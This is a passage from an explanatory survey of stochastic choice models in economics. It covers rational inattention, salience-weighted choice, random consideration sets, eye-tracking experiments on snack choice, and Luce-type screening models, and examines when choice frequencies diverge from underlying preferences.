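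The result needs two further conditions. The head starts must not lead her to choose in a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a each more often than the reverse. They must also give the same initial odds at every deadline. For two options of nearly equal utility, the head start must therefore be a constant fraction of the threshold. A head start of half the threshold, for example, corresponds to initial odds of 3 to 1. If people lower their threshold under time pressure but keep a head start of the same size, their bias grows, and no single α describes them.

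*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) extends the procedure to almost any method of comparing two options, including methods that favour the option the person already holds. In the paper's formula, this reluctance to switch is equally strong whichever of the two options she holds, so it cancels from the odds. It slows her search but, after enough comparisons, leaves the weights unchanged. A head start, by contrast, misaligns the weights when it belongs to a particular option and applies in every comparison involving that option.

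Baldassi and colleagues point out that their procedure takes the limit on the number of comparisons as given. People often decide for themselves how much to find out, and that decision can itself create a bias.

### When information has a price

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) study a person who doesn't know how good her options are. The state is whatever determines the options' values on a given occasion. She starts with beliefs about how likely each state is and can then learn whatever she likes about the actual state, at a cost of λ for each unit by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty. The unit comes from information theory, and the cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask.

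They prove that if she does this as well as possible, her chance of choosing x in state s is

P(x) exp(u(x, s)/λ) / (sum of P(y) exp(u(y, s)/λ) over all options y in the menu),

where P(x) is her average probability of choosing x across all the states, each counted according to how likely she thinks it is. This is the biased formula with α(x) = log P(x). An option that she usually ends up choosing gets extra weight even on occasions when it is bad. If she has no way to tell the options apart beforehand, P(x) is the same for all of them and the plain logit form returns.

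Suppose a commuter can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is better by 1 on 63.9% of days and the tunnel is better by 1 on the rest. She knows these frequencies but has to make an effort to find out what today is like, and λ is 1. Let q be the share of all days on which she takes the bridge. Averaging her chance of taking it over the two kinds of day must give back q:

0.639 × qe/(qe + 1 − q) + 0.361 × q/(q + (1 − q)e) = q,

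where e is about 2.718. The solution, leaving aside the extremes of never and always taking the bridge, is q = (0.639(1 + e) − 1)/(e − 1), or about 0.80.

When the bridge is better, its weight is 0.8 × e, or about 2.17, against 0.2 for the tunnel, so she takes the bridge 92% of the time. When the tunnel is better, its weight is 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, against 0.8 for the bridge, so she takes the tunnel only about 40% of the time. The reversal condition holds because the bias gap, log(0.8/0.2) or about 1.39, exceeds the utility gap divided by λ, which is 1.

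### Why choosing the worse option more often can be optimal

She can't easily do better on tunnel days, because she doesn't know which days those are until she has paid to find out. She therefore needs one plan for all days. The table compares four plans, with the better crossing worth 1 and the worse one 0.

| Plan | Right on bridge days | Right on tunnel days | Right overall | Cost of information | Net payoff |
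|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check, always take the bridge | 100% | 0% | 64% | 0 | 0.639 |
| The optimal plan | 92% | 40% | 73% | 0.072 | 0.659 |
| Be equally accurate on both kinds of day | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.103 | 0.628 |
| Find out for certain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.654 | 0.346 |

The even-handed plan is right as often as the optimal one, but it takes more effort because it makes less use of what she already knows. It is worse than never checking. The optimal plan beats never checking by only 0.02, so in this example checking is barely worth the effort. If the bridge were better on more than about 73% of days, she would stop checking and never use the tunnel.

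Taking the bridge on a tunnel day is a mistake in the sense that she gets the worse crossing, but no other plan would have given her a higher expected payoff after costs, so the plan itself contains no error. Training her to choose more carefully would make her worse off. A sign showing the better crossing would help, because it would give her the information for free and raise her net payoff from 0.659 to 1.

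Preferences still cannot be safely inferred from weights. An analyst who sees her only on tunnel days will see her take the bridge 60% of the time and wrongly conclude that it is better for her on those days. He could avoid this error by pooling all days, since the bridge is better on average and she takes it more often overall. But pooling doesn't always work. Matějka and McKay describe a traveller who chooses between a train and two buses. In one version, exactly one bus is fast each day, and she doesn't know which. A fast bus is worth 1, a slow one 0 and the train 1/2. She never takes the train, because she does better by finding out something about the buses. With λ at 0.4, she would still never take the train if it were worth 0.6, although each bus is worth only 0.5 on average. She would take the slow bus about 8% of the time, even though the train would be better than it every day.

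The defence of the commuter's plan also assumes that her beliefs are right. Suppose that roadworks have made the bridge the better crossing on only 20% of days and she hasn't noticed. She will investigate and choose as before on each kind of day, so she will be right only about 51% of the time, whereas taking the tunnel every day would make her right 80% of the time. Her choices on tunnel days are the same whether or not her beliefs are accurate, so an analyst can't tell from those choices whether she is using her experience well or relying on an outdated belief. The analyst also needs to know how often each kind of day occurs and how often she believes it does.

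The decision maker's beliefs may also change from day to day. Kristensen and Zhu model this by letting her beliefs depend on features she already knows, such as prices. Her average choice probabilities, and therefore her biases, then differ between occasions with different prices.

### Where the two models disagree

The initial bias stays fixed as noise falls in the deadline model, but it changes in Matějka and McKay's model. If λ halves to 0.5, the commuter takes the bridge on 68% of days instead of 80%, and her chance of taking the tunnel on a tunnel day rises from 40% to 77%. With the old bias it would have risen to only 65%. The extra improvement occurs because she relies less on her prior beliefs when information is easier to acquire. An analyst who assumed a fixed bias would mistake this extra improvement for a larger utility gap.

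The menu can also change the bias. Matějka and McKay give an example with two states, one much more likely than the other. A safe option pays 1/2 in both states, and a second option pays 1 in the rare state and nothing in the common one. The decision maker takes the safe option without checking the state. Now add a third option that pays a great deal in the common state and loses as much in the rare one. Checking becomes worthwhile, and when she learns that the state may be the rare one, she sometimes takes the second option, which she never took before. Adding the third option has raised the probability of the second, so her choices violate regularity. Fixed biases cannot produce this violation, because choices then follow the Luce rule on every menu.

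Matějka and McKay's model can't explain every misaligned pair, because in it a person never chooses an option that is worse than another in every state. She needs no information to rule it out. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, assumes that identifying the options takes attention, as learning the state does. People then sometimes end up with an option that is worse in every respect without deliberately choosing it. When options are hard to identify, choices lean towards the characteristics most common in the surroundings. Engh suggests that a designer can make people better off without estimating their utility, by exposing them more to what they already tend to choose. But if they choose it because of a bias unrelated to utility, more exposure could steer them further towards the worse option.

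## How salience and limited attention favour worse options

People can't choose what they don't notice, so a bright package, a familiar brand or a place at eye level gives a product an advantage even if it is no better than its neighbours. In the deadline model, this advantage is part of the initial bias, and choices at any one deadline still follow the Luce rule. Attention plays a different role in two other models, so the odds between two options can change from one menu to another. An analyst can use these changes to infer which option is better, which is impossible when choices follow the Luce rule.

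### A share for salience and a correction for utility

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice*, give each option two numbers. One is its utility u(x), and the other is its salience m(x), a positive number that is higher for options that come to mind more easily. The probability of choosing x from menu A is

p(x, A) = m(x)/m(A) + m(x) × (u(x) − ū(A)),

where m(A) is the total salience of the options in A, and ū(A) is their average utility when each option counts in proportion to its salience.

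The first term is the Luce rule with salience as the choice weight. The second term adds probability to options better than the average and takes it from those below it. These gains and losses cancel, so the probabilities still add up to one.

Suppose option a has a utility of 1 and a salience of 0.2, while option b has a utility of 0.5 and a salience of 0.6. On salience alone, a person would choose a 25% of the time. The weighted average utility is (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.625, and a's utility is 0.375 above it, which adds 0.2 × 0.375, or 7.5 percentage points. The person therefore chooses a 32.5% of the time and b 67.5%, although a is better. For the person to choose a half the time, its utility would have to exceed b's by about 1.67 instead of 0.5.

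In this model, utility can affect her choices more than salience can. If a's utility advantage grew to 5, she would always choose a. But if the other numbers stay the same, b's share can't reach 90% however salient b becomes. Heavy advertising could therefore lead her to choose a worse product most of the time, but not always.

The formula comes from an optimisation problem in which a person sets her choice probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a cost of p(x, A)²/(2m(x)) for each option. The marginal cost of choosing x is p(x, A)/m(x), which is lower for more salient options at any given probability. At the optimum, u(x) − p(x, A)/m(x) must be the same for every option she chooses, since otherwise she could gain by shifting probability between them. Solving for p(x, A) and making the probabilities add up to one gives the formula, which holds as long as every resulting probability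 is positive.

Whether she is making a mistake depends on what these costs are. Her expected utility before costs is about 0.66, and tossing a coin would raise it to 0.75. But if the costs are real effort, tossing a coin would leave her worse off, because its cost is 0.83, compared with 0.64 for her actual choices.

Chambers and colleagues also show that their model produces Luce choices only when all the options have the same utility, in which case the Luce weights reflect only salience. An analyst who accepts this model and finds constant odds must conclude that the person is indifferent between the options, whereas one who accepts the plain logit form would use the same data to rank them from best to worst.

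### Finding the better option by adding a third

When utilities differ, an analyst can separate them from salience by comparing menus. Suppose he adds an option c with a utility of 0.5 and a salience of 0.2. The person's probability of choosing a falls by 4.5 percentage points, from 32.5% to 28%, and her probability of choosing b falls by 13.5 points, from 67.5% to 54%. The ratio of these falls is 1 to 3, the same as the ratio of the saliences of a and b, because a new option takes probability from the existing options in proportion to their saliences.

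The analyst can now set the saliences of a and b at 1 and 3 and divide each option's probability by its salience. This gives 0.28 for a and 0.54/3 = 0.18 for b. The option with the higher result is the better one, so he correctly ranks a first. With Luce choices, the same calculation would always give a tie, since adding an option reduces the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion.

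In an example from Chambers and colleagues, a person chooses 50–50 from every pair of four options, so her choices from pairs reveal no preference. From every menu of three that contains x, however, she chooses x 30% of the time and each of the others 35%. Adding a third option to a pair therefore reduces x's share by 20 percentage points and its rival's by 15, which means x is more salient by a factor of 4/3. Since x is more salient but only ties in pairs, it must be worse than the others. The model predicts that she will choose x about 19% of the time from all four options, and each of the others about 27%.

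Larger menus favour better options in this model, sometimes enough that a better option comes to be chosen more often than a worse one. If a shop stocks six identical versions of b alongside a, the person chooses a 14.7% of the time and each version of b 14.2%. However many more copies of b the shop adds, a's share never falls below 10%. Under the Luce rule, the odds between a and each copy would stay the same as copies were added, and a's share would shrink towards zero.

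An analyst can test the model by checking whether the two falls have the same ratio whichever option he adds. But a perfect fit doesn't prove that u measures welfare. Chambers and colleagues prove that a population of fully rational people with different tastes could generate the same probabilities. If the data come from a market, a 67.5% share for b may mean that 67.5% of customers prefer it. The case for a bias is stronger when all the choices come from one person with stable tastes, or when the analyst has separate evidence of how visible each option is.

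### Overlooking the better option

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, describe a person who always picks the best option she considers, but doesn't always consider every option. She considers each option x with a fixed probability γ(x), independently of the others. If she considers none of them, she takes nothing. To choose x, she must consider it and overlook everything better, so

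p(x, A) = γ(x) × (product of 1 − γ(y) over every y in A that is better than x).

Suppose option a is better for a person than option b, and she considers a with probability 0.3 and, independently, b with probability 0.9. She chooses a whenever she considers it, which is 30% of the time. She chooses b when she considers b but not a, which is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. In the remaining 7% she considers neither and chooses nothing. An analyst who infers preferences from choice frequencies will conclude that she prefers b, because she chooses it about twice as often as a.

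He can discover the error by removing options. If he removes a, her probability of choosing b rises from 63% to 90%, because she no longer passes over b for something better. If he removes b instead, she still chooses a 30% of the time, because b never stopped her from choosing a. In this model, removing an option raises the choice probabilities of worse options and leaves those of better options unchanged.

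The next table compares these results with the predictions of a Luce rule that includes taking nothing as a third option and fits the full menu exactly.

| Available options | Random consideration: a, b, nothing | Luce rule: a, b, nothing |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 30%, 63%, 7% | 30%, 63%, 7% |
| b only | –, 90%, 10% | –, 90%, 10% |
| a only | 30%, –, 70% | 81%, –, 19% |

The two models make the same prediction when a is removed, so that test can't distinguish them. Removing b can, because no Luce weights could keep a's choice probability at 30% both with and without b unless b's weight were zero, which the Luce model doesn't allow.

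The odds between a and b can also change when a third option is added, but only if it ranks between them. Suppose c is worse than a but better than b, and she considers it 80% of the time. From all three options she chooses a 30% of the time, c 56% and b 12.6%. Adding c removes most of b's share and none of a's, so she now chooses a more often than b.

Once the analyst knows the decision maker's ranking, he can tell how often she considers her best option, because that equals how often she chooses it. Manzini and Mariotti also show how to work out the attention probabilities without knowing the ranking, from how often she chooses nothing.

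In Manzini and Mariotti's model, intransitive choice frequencies are also evidence that some worse option gets more attention than a better one, because they can arise only if the order of attention conflicts with the preference ranking. In one of their examples, a person prefers a to b and b to c, but considers a with probability 4/9, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 9/10. She chooses b over c half the time, and c over a half the time. If these frequencies reflected a consistent strength of preference, she would choose b over a at least half the time, but she does so only 28% of the time. The Luce rule excludes such patterns.

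In the weighted linear model, advertising that makes b more salient takes choices away from a. In the random consideration model, drawing more attention to b leaves the probability of choosing a at 30%. It only makes the person less likely to leave with nothing, which benefits her if b is better than nothing. In this model, an advertising campaign for b would hurt her only if it also distracted her from a.

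### When removing options is not enough

The random consideration model assumes that the probability of considering an option is the same in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if this probability can vary freely with the menu, any preference ranking fits any set of choice probabilities strictly between zero and one. The analyst can then infer no more about preferences than from Luce data with a free initial bias. Manzini and Mariotti defend their assumption with a study of brand choice that found little connection between considering one brand and considering another. This is some support, but it doesn't show that attention to a brand stays the same when the number of rivals changes.

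If a person has to choose something, her choices may not reveal which option she prefers. Suppose she looks again whenever she fails to notice any option. In the example, she would choose a about 32% of the time and b about 68%. But someone who prefers b, and considers b with probability 0.5 and a with probability 0.48, would choose them at the same rates. Removing a or b wouldn't distinguish the two people, because both would always choose the remaining option.

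Even when the model fits, the same choices could have another explanation. Perhaps the person noticed every option but was "in the mood" for a on 30% of occasions and for b on 90%, and chose the better of the options she felt like having. Manzini and Mariotti suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose she orders b in a restaurant and the waiter brings a by mistake. She will be pleased if she had overlooked a, but annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it.

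Under weaker assumptions about attention, choices can reveal almost nothing about preferences. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) assume only that removing an option a person ignores doesn't change what she considers. When they applied this assumption to data from an existing experiment with ten options, they couldn't recover any preferences for 63% of the subjects. One reason is that a subject whose choices are perfectly consistent may have considered only the option she chose each time.

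Freer and Nosratabadi then assumed that everyone considers at least two options whenever two or more are available. More than 99% of the subjects who fitted the first model also fitted this one. The added assumption let them recover at least 5 of the 45 possible comparisons for every subject. They recovered 9 on average, which is only about a third of what they would have recovered by assuming full attention.

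### Bright snacks and fast choices

*Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) measured how strongly visibility affects choice compared with liking. Seven hungry participants ranked 15 snacks, then each made 1,050 choices between pairs of them. On every trial, the researchers left one of the two snacks unchanged and dimmed everything else on the screen to 65% of its normal brightness. The snacks appeared for 70 to 500 milliseconds, and participants looked towards the one they wanted. At the end, each participant ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

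When participants saw the snacks for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness affected their choices more than liking did. This implies that when the two conflicted, people on average chose the bright, less-liked snack more than half the time. With longer exposures, liking mattered more, although brightness still had some effect at 500 milliseconds.

The size of the effect depended on how strongly participants preferred one snack to the other. When their ranks for the two snacks differed by seven places or more, they chose the better-liked snack over 70% of the time at exposures of 300 milliseconds or longer, even when the other was brighter. When the ranks were closer, they chose the bright, less-liked snack at least 40% of the time at every exposure. This is a large bias, but 40% is less than half, so at the longer exposures brightness made the less-liked snack a more frequent choice without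 making it the more likely one.

Two smaller experiments, both with the same five participants, added a distraction. Participants kept a running count while choosing, adding or subtracting one each time a cross on the screen changed colour. When they chose with their eyes, liking clearly became the stronger influence only at 1.5 seconds. When they pressed buttons, it did so at one second. Milosavljevic and colleagues note that people usually take between half a second and two seconds to make food choices of this kind. Brightness could therefore outweigh liking at ordinary speeds, at least for people who are doing something else at the same time.

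The samples were tiny, although each participant made hundreds of choices, as is normal in vision research. A more important limit is that the data can't show that a particular person had misaligned weights for a particular pair. The reversal is an average over many pairs, and each participant in the first experiment saw each of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 snacks only twice at each exposure. Brightness also favoured the better-liked snack on some trials and the other snack on the rest, whereas bright packaging in a shop would help the same product every time.

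### The middle of the display

Position can have the same effect as brightness. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011), 41 students rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5 and then made 75 choices from displays of 4, 9 or 16 snacks. They had three seconds for each choice, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

The students were good at choosing among the snacks they saw. They took the best snack they had seen 76% of the time in displays of four, 73% in displays of nine and 69% in displays of 16. Picking at random from what they had seen would have given 30%, 20% and 18%. But their first looks went to snacks only slightly better than average, so the order of their search had little to do with quality. In displays of 16, they saw the best snack only 43% of the time.

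A snack's position strongly affected whether the students looked at it. In the displays of nine, they chose the snack in the centre almost 60% more often than similar snacks elsewhere, or about one time in six instead of one in nine. This is partly because they had to stare at a cross in the middle of the screen before each display appeared. Shoppers don't do this, so the figure may not apply to a supermarket shelf.

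This shifts choice probabilities but does not in itself make a worse snack more likely to be chosen than a better one. The researchers placed the snacks at random, so the centre helped good and bad snacks equally often. If being in the centre multiplies a snack's choice weight by about 1.6, a worse snack there will be chosen more often than a better one elsewhere only when the better one's weight is normally less than 1.6 times as large. The order would reverse for snacks with similar weights, but a snack that someone dislikes would still be chosen less often than a favourite. Reutskaja and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to check how often such reversals happened.

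Position had a larger effect when it happened to line up with quality. Reutskaja and colleagues scored each choice as 0% if the snack was as good as the average one on display and 100% if it was the best. The average score was 91% in the quarter of displays where a student's favourites were in the places that student tended to look, and 30% in the quarter where the worst snacks were in those places. Even in the second group, the students did better than they would have by picking at random, so their weights may have been misaligned with their preferences for some pairs but still favoured better snacks overall.

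These experiments forced people to look quickly. NOMIS Foundation's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* (2023) describes later work by Antonio Rangel, who took part in both studies, and his colleagues. They found evidence that seeing the other options out of the corner of their eye helps people make good decisions. They suggest that people may be easier to influence where they see only one item at a time, as they often do in online shops.

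### Does attention stay the same across menus?

The eye-tracking results partly support Manzini and Mariotti's model, since people chose well from a partly random set of noticed options. But the model also assumes that each option has a fixed chance of being noticed, whatever else is on display, and the results count against this. On average, people saw 83% of the snacks in displays of four but only 34.5% in displays of 16, and they were more likely to stop searching after they had seen something good.

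Changes in attention can mislead an analyst who infers preferences by removing options. If a shop takes away a worse snack, shoppers have more time to notice the better one and will choose it more often. Removing either snack then makes shoppers choose the other more often, which can't happen when attention is fixed. An analyst who tested both removals would see that the fixed-attention model had failed. One who removed only the worse snack would see the better one gain and wrongly conclude that the removed snack was the better of the two.

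Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard*, tested Manzini and Mariotti's model on a larger scale, with 12,297 choices by 2,135 people online. The experiment included every possible menu, and participants had to solve a small mental task, which was hard, medium or easy, to understand each option. The researchers allowed for people having different preferences. They could not reject the model when the task was hard, but they rejected it at the other two levels. They could not reject a more flexible model, in which the chance of considering an option can depend on the menu, at any of the three levels.

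With that more flexible model, Aguiar and colleagues estimated that when the task was hard, up to 24% of people missed their best option because they hadn't considered everything. The figure fell to 17% at medium difficulty and 4% when the task was easy, while the estimated preferences stayed the same. This is good evidence that inattention causes mistakes and that clearer information would prevent many of them, but it isn't evidence of reversals, because a quarter of people can miss their best option without any worse option becoming more popular than a better one.

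## Models that screen options first and then choose by weight

Every option has a positive weight under the Luce rule, so a person who follows it sometimes chooses even the worst option. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, describe a drinker, Alice, whose choices don't fit this rule. She usually chooses wine over beer and beer over soda, but in each case she sometimes chooses the other drink. Between wine and soda, she always chooses wine. Giving soda a weight of zero can't explain her choices, because she would then never choose soda over beer either.

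The general Luce model accommodates her by adding a stage. From each menu A she first keeps a set of options, written c(A), and then applies the Luce rule to what is left:

p(x, A) = w(x) / (sum of the weights of all options in c(A)) if x is in c(A), and 0 otherwise.

Alice keeps both drinks from {wine, beer} and from {beer, soda}, but only wine from {wine, soda}. From all three she keeps wine and beer. If her weights for wine, beer and soda are 3, 2 and 1, she chooses wine over beer 60% of the time and beer over soda 67% of the time. She keeps the same set of options, c(A), whenever she faces A, whereas in the random consideration model the options a person notices vary from one occasion to the next.

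An analyst with enough data can observe both stages. The options Alice never takes from a menu are the ones she drops, and the odds between the options she keeps give him their weights. He can even compare the weights of wine and soda, which she never keeps together, by comparing each with beer. He might therefore learn something about her preferences from her screening that he can't learn from the weights, depending on why she drops options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, mention that she may eliminate the dropped options after considering them or never pay attention to them.

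### When the weights only break ties

In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove, without assuming Positivity, that a person satisfies the Choice Axiom exactly when she uses some ranking, which may have ties, to keep only the best options in each menu and then chooses among them using Luce weights.

The ranking follows from the axiom, under which p(x, A) = p(x, B) × p(B, A) when B is a smaller menu inside A and x is in B. If she sometimes chooses something in B when she faces A, then p(B, A) is above zero, so p(x, A) is above zero exactly when p(x, B) is. The options she keeps from B are therefore the ones in B that she keeps from A. Economists call this property the weak axiom of revealed preference, and a standard theorem shows that a person who satisfies it behaves as if she kept the options at the top of a ranking.

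Suppose the canteen customer finds soup and salad equally good and both better than pie. Soup has a weight of 2 and salad a weight of 1, so she chooses soup two thirds of the time and salad one third when both are available. She chooses pie only when neither is available. The analyst can correctly infer that pie is worse, but he can't infer a preference between soup and salad from the 2 to 1 odds, because she finds them equally good. Pie's weight could be 100 or 0.01 without changing her choices, since she always screens pie out when soup or salad is available. In this model the weights can't contradict the preference ranking, because the data determine only the relative weights of options that tie.

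On this reading of the theorem, people who follow the ordinary Luce rule find every option equally good, because they keep them all. This is awkward, since the customer with weights of 6, 3 and 1 would have no reason to care what the canteen serves. Ok and Tserenjigmid show how strained the reading can be with the example of someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time and never chooses z when x or y is available. They accept that her choices fit a tie between x and y, but think it more plausible that she prefers x and that the other 1% comes from mistakes or passing moods. They conclude that choices of this form are necessary for a tie but don't establish one.

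The model matches the deadline model with unlimited time, which few real choosers have. When time is limited, every option has some chance of being chosen.

Luce stated the Choice Axiom in two ways, and the theorem depends on which one an analyst uses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the 1957 version. Horan points out in *Extended Luce Rules* that Luce's 1959 book applies the product formula only to menus in which no option always beats another in a pair. For other menus, the book requires that removing an option that always loses to another leave the remaining probabilities unchanged. The two versions are equivalent under Positivity, but Alice satisfies only the later one. She sometimes takes beer from the full menu and sometimes takes soda from {beer, soda}, so the 1957 formula requires that she sometimes take soda from the full menu, which she never does. Horan shows that the 1959 version,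 with one extra condition on the odds, gives a first stage based on a transitive relation (if x eliminates y and y eliminates z, then x eliminates z), but the options that survive it need not be equally good.

### When a new option helps an old one

Screening can violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose Alice screens as before, but her weights are 9 for soda, 1 for beer and 1 for wine. When only beer and soda are available, she chooses beer 10% of the time. When wine is added, she screens out soda and chooses beer 50% of the time. With the earlier weights of 1 for soda, 2 for beer and 3 for wine, adding wine lowers the probability of beer from 67% to 40%.

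Caliari and Petri, in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, study when this can happen. Their first theorem is that regularity holds for every set of weights exactly when a person keeps the top options of a ranking with ties, as in the tie-breaking model. When a menu grows, such a person either keeps all the old top options, perhaps with some new ones, or drops them all, and neither change can make an old option more likely to be chosen. Regularity also requires that she never drop an option from a small menu that she keeps from a larger one. If her screening meets this requirement but doesn't follow such a ranking, there is a menu from which she keeps x and y, and a larger one from which she keeps x but not y. If y's weight is large enough, she almost never chooses x from the smaller menu and chooses it more often from the larger one.

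Alice's weights of 9, 1 and 1 conflict with her screening. She keeps beer and drops soda from the full menu, which suggests that beer is better, but soda has nine times beer's weight. Caliari and Petri therefore consider weights that agree with the screening, meaning that x has more weight than y if she ever keeps x and drops y from the same menu. They call such weights "aligned", but weights that agree with the screening also agree with the preference ranking only if the screening itself follows preference.

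Weights that agree with the screening exist only if the screening contains no cycles, such as keeping x over y, y over z and z over x. Caliari and Petri cite an older result showing that screening without cycles always works like a threshold. Each option x has a value v(x), and the person keeps every option whose value is within some distance of the best value in the menu. The distance can differ between menus. Combining such a threshold with weights that agree with it gives the general threshold Luce model. The values and weights can be the same numbers but don't have to be.

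Alice fits this model if wine, beer and soda have values of 3, 2 and 1 and she keeps anything within 1 of the best. If juice also has a value of 1, she keeps all three drinks when choosing from beer, soda and juice, but drops soda and juice when wine is added. If her weights are nearly equal, adding wine raises beer's share from about a third to about a half, so regularity fails even though higher-valued drinks have higher weights. If the weights are 2 for soda, 4 for juice, 8 for beer and 16 for wine, beer's share falls from 57% to 33%, and regularity holds.

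In the threshold model, at least one set of weights that agree with preferences satisfies regularity exactly when the screening is path-independent. Screening is path-independent if screening two parts of a menu separately, and then screening the survivors together, leaves the same options as screening the whole menu at once. Caliari and Petri prove the equivalence with weights that double at each step, so that a new option outweighs all the options it eliminates combined.

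All agreeing weights satisfy regularity only if the screening meets two conditions. First, if Alice keeps an option from a large menu, she must also keep it from every smaller menu that contains it. Second, if she keeps some option from both a small menu and a larger one, she must keep at least as many options from the larger one. She breaks the second condition when adding wine to the menu reduces the drinks she keeps from three to two. Regularity is hardest to satisfy with equal weights, because they give the options that drop out as much weight as possible relative to the ones that replace them.

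An analyst therefore can't conclude from a failure of regularity that the weights and the screening disagree. He can check for disagreement directly by comparing the odds with the record of which options the chooser keeps and drops.

### Which violations count as choice overload

In the juice example, adding wine to the menu makes Alice more likely to choose beer, which violates regularity. If her screening follows her preferences, this happens because she stops choosing soda and juice, which she likes less. It would then be a mistake to treat the violation as a sign of choice overload, in which a larger menu leads people to choose worse, as researchers often do.

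Caliari and Petri therefore add a welfare test. They classify a failure of regularity as choice overload unless the larger menu is at least as good as the smaller one for every utility function that agrees with the screening. To pass, the probability that Alice chooses something at least as good as any given option must not fall when the menu grows, under every complete ranking consistent with the screening. She passes when wine is added, because she chose soda or juice about two thirds of the time before and never does afterward.

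They test every such utility function because the screening reveals only part of the ranking. It puts wine and beer above soda and juice, but doesn't show whether wine is better than beer. Testing every function also means the result doesn't depend on whether the values used for screening are the same as the weights used in the final choice.

Their fourth theorem is that, in the threshold model, choice overload occurs exactly when an option that a person drops from a small menu comes back in a larger one. Suppose Alice's utilities and choice weights are both 3 for wine, 2 for beer and 1 for soda. From a menu of two, she keeps any drink whose utility is within 1 of the best, but a menu of three confuses her, so she keeps any drink within 2. From wine and soda, she always chooses wine. When beer is added, she keeps all three and chooses soda a sixth of the time, and her average utility falls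 from 3 to about 2.33.

Caliari and Petri are deliberately cautious about calling a violation harmless, so their definition of "welfare-decreasing" also covers some violations by people who gain. This version of Alice's screening reveals only that wine is better than soda. If beer's weight and utility were both 10, adding it would raise her average utility from 3 to about 7.9. Caliari and Petri would still call the violation "welfare-decreasing", because someone else who screened in the same way could lose.

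Their results also help distinguish two explanations for choice overload. In a model by Mira Frick, people discriminate less well in larger menus, as Alice did when beer brought soda back. In a model by Juan Sebastián Lleras and colleagues, people overlook good options in larger menus. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z might notice only y when all three are available, but notice both x and y when z is absent. She then keeps y over x when z is available and x over y when it isn't. This is a cycle, so no weights can agree with her screening. Caliari and Petri show that overload within the threshold model must come from poorer discrimination, while overload outside it fits only the inattention model. The test is useful if these are the only two possible explanations, but an analyst would have to rule out others on different grounds.

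Inattention also allows another interpretation of Alice's weights of 9, 1 and 1 for soda, beer and wine. Soda may be her favourite, and she overlooks it when the menu includes wine. If the weights are her utilities, adding wine lowers her average utility from 8.2 to 1. Alternatively, soda may be the drink she likes least, so she drops it when wine is available and chooses it so often over beer only out of habit. If her utilities for soda, beer and wine are 1, 2 and 3, adding wine raises her average from 1.1 to 2.5. Her choices are the same in both cases, so a bar owner who wanted to please her would need to know which was true before changing the menu.

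### How closely the two stages must agree

Authors of screening models make different assumptions about the connection between the stages.

| Model | What the person drops | Must the weights agree with the screening? |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaking | Everything not tied for best | No, since they only compare tied options |
| Two-stage Luce | Any option that another one dominates | No |
| General threshold Luce | Options too far below the best, with a threshold that can vary | Yes, whenever she keeps one option and drops another |
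| Horan's threshold rule | Options whose range of utilities lies wholly below another's | Yes, including indirect comparisons |
| Fixed-ratio threshold | Options with too small a fraction of the largest weight | Yes, because the weights determine the screening |

Echenique and Saito proposed the two-stage and fixed-ratio models. In the two-stage model, one option dominates another if Alice never chooses the second when the first is available. Dominance must be transitive but can conflict with the weights, so weights of 9, 1 and 1 are allowed. In the fixed-ratio model, x dominates y when w(x)/w(y) exceeds a set limit. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a limit of 2.5, wine dominates soda but there is no dominance in the other two pairs, which is Alice's original pattern. The analyst can test the fixed-ratio model by checking whether the weight ratio is larger for every pair with dominance than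 for any pair without it. Weights of 9, 1 and 1 fail this test because soda has nine times as much weight as the wine that dominates it.

*Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) gives each option a weight and a range of possible utilities that must include the weight. Options with higher weights must have higher ranges. In Horan's example of a conflict, options a, b and c have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A person always chooses b over c, but she chooses a over b 60% of the time and a over c only 75% of the time. The only direct elimination, of c by b, agrees with the weights. But because b eliminates c and a doesn't, b ranks indirectly above a, even though a has more weight. Caliari and Petri's condition allows these choices, but Horan's doesn't. He detects the conflict with a condition from Luce's book, which requires that if she chooses a over b at least half the time and always chooses b over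 c, she always chooses a over c.

Some evidence counts against such close agreement. In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan notes that his threshold rule and the tie-breaking model both imply strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a person chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, she chooses a over c at least as often as she makes either of those choices. According to a survey he cites, people often violate this condition but rarely violate a weaker condition, which requires only that she choose a over c at least half the time. The violations also count against the ordinary Luce rule, but they leave open whether people follow the looser screening models.

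Horan also points out that the apparent screening may only reflect a small sample. If someone takes soda 2% of the time, an analyst who watches 50 choices has a 36% chance of never seeing her take it. He might then conclude that she screens soda out, when she follows the ordinary Luce rule and soda has a low weight. In that case the apparent screening is no independent evidence of her preferences. An initial bias against soda would make her choose it rarely, and the analyst could mistake its absence from a small sample for a judgement that it is inferior.

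### Indifference, indecision and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid start with three reasons why someone with stable preferences might vary her choices. For each reason, they ask which choice data fit it and what ranking follows.

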